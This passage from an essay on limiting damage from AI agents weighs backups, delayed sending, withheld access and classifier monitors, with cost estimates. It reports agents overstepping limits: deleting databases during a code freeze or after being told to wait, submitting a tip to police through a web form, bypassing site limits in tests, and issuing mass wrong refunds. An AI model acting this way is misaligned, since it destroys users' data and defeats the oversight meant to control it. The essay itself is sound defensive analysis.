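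Restoring old data can also erase newer data. Replit's restore function replaces the live data with an earlier version, so if a shop notices a deletion after three days and restores the data from just before it, the shop loses three days of new orders. After a restore, users can go further back but not forward again, so they have to choose the time carefully. They can first look through the old data without changing anything. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, also describes a preview that runs an earlier version of the app, with matching code and data, in a temporary environment.

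A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. A single request deleted PocketOS's database and the backups stored with it. If the company had kept another copy with a different provider, under a password the agent didn't have, it could have begun restoring the data without waiting for Railway.

Separate backups are usually less recent than the live data. Suppose a rental firm takes 600 reservations a day, spread evenly, and makes a backup every midnight. A deletion at 3 p.m. would lose 375 reservations even if the restore worked perfectly. Continuous history avoids this gap, so Replit offers daily backups alongside it rather than replacing it. The history recovers the latest data, and the daily copies don't depend on how far back the history goes.

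### Delayed sending

Some email programs hold a message in a queue for a few seconds after a person presses "send", so the person can undo it. An agent's messages can wait much longer, because most recipients don't know when the agent wrote them.

A delay reduces the number of outputs that escape before someone stops an agent:

outputs that escape = output rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop − delay)

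If the delay is longer than the other three times combined, no faulty output takes effect. The retailer's agents issued 1,440 wrong refunds in the 36 minutes before the supervisor switched them off. If each refund had waited 30 minutes in a queue that the supervisor could cancel, only 240 would have gone out. A one-hour delay would have stopped them all, and few customers would have minded, since card refunds often take days to arrive.

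This calculation assumes that the supervisor notices the problem just as quickly, which is plausible if the supervisor watches the queue but not if the first sign of trouble is a recipient's complaint. Recipients can't complain about an email before they receive it, so delaying sending can postpone detection by as long as it postpones the effect. A person or program therefore has to examine the queue. Delayed deletion avoids this problem because the item disappears from view immediately, even though it is erased later.

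Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip, so delaying it by an hour, or even a week, would have achieved nothing by itself. A simple program that paused every form addressed to a police or government website could have caught it within the hour.

A voice agent can't delay its spoken answers for long, but the written confirmation it sends after a call can wait ten minutes. If a monitor finds the wrong 60-day limit in the transcript before then, the retailer can correct the confirmation and use it to tell the caller about the mistake.

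### Withheld access

The safest agent for a given task is one that lacks the means to cause harm. Instructions influence what a model is likely to do, but only software outside the model can make an action impossible. In three of the four incidents, people relied mainly on written instructions. Lemkin declared a code freeze and Yue told OpenClaw to wait, but both agents went ahead. Anthropic gave Claude a list of forbidden actions, but the list did not mention forms.

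Before the SaaStr incident, a Replit app had one database for both development and live use. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate the two automatically and restrict the agent to the development database by default. If the agent wrongly deletes a table there, it destroys only test data. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but it can't change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze.

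Anthropic withdrew access on a larger scale, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This makes the tests less realistic, but a saved copy of a web page can still show whether a model would fill in a form, without sending the form to a police department.

Many useful agents need some access to live systems, which a company can limit by granting narrow permissions that expire. SaaStr recommends that agents get direct access to live data only with explicit, temporary authorisation. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment, so it did not need a permission that covered the live database.

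Companies also have to verify that the access is gone. In the four security tests that Anthropic reviewed, the organisers told Claude that it had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Before each test, a program could have tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the session if it succeeded.

### Why a small irreversible share adds up

One could object that controls on every agent might be a greater burden than the rare permanent loss, because few of an agent's actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated the share at 0.8% for agents built on its models. The incidents above seem to support the objection, since both companies got their data back and the police did not see the tip until Anthropic told them about it.

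If a company's agents take a million actions a day and only 0.8% are irreversible, that is still 8,000 irreversible actions a day. If one in a thousand of those is wrong, the company makes eight irreversible mistakes a day, or 2,920 a year. At an average residual loss of 200 dollars each, these mistakes cost 584,000 dollars a year, and a single deleted database could cost more than that.

A single agent that takes 200 actions a day, 0.8% of them irreversible, takes 584 irreversible actions a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the agent has a 44% chance of making at least one irreversible mistake that year (1 − 0.999⁵⁸⁴).

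The recoveries in the two database incidents don't show that such losses are rare either. Lemkin recovered his data because Replit had kept earlier versions and he ignored the agent's advice. PocketOS depended on its hosting company to recover its data. Both recoveries were possible only because copies of the data had survived.

Protection takes less work because only a small share of actions are irreversible. Asking people to approve all 8,000 irreversible actions, at 30 seconds each, would still take 67 hours of work a day, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that they would miss most of the dangerous ones. A classifier with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode would miss 17% of the wrong actions, cutting mistakes from 2,920 a year to about 500. It would also block about 32 correct actions a day, few enough for one person to examine properly, although the number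 could be higher because irreversible actions tend to look more suspicious than ordinary ones.

The company could reduce the remaining 500 irreversible mistakes a year by making more actions reversible. If half of the mistakes are deletions, and a 30-day delay lets the company recover 95% of the deleted data, about 260 would be left. Most of those would be messages, disclosures and payments, for which the company has to choose between a longer delay and giving the agent less access.
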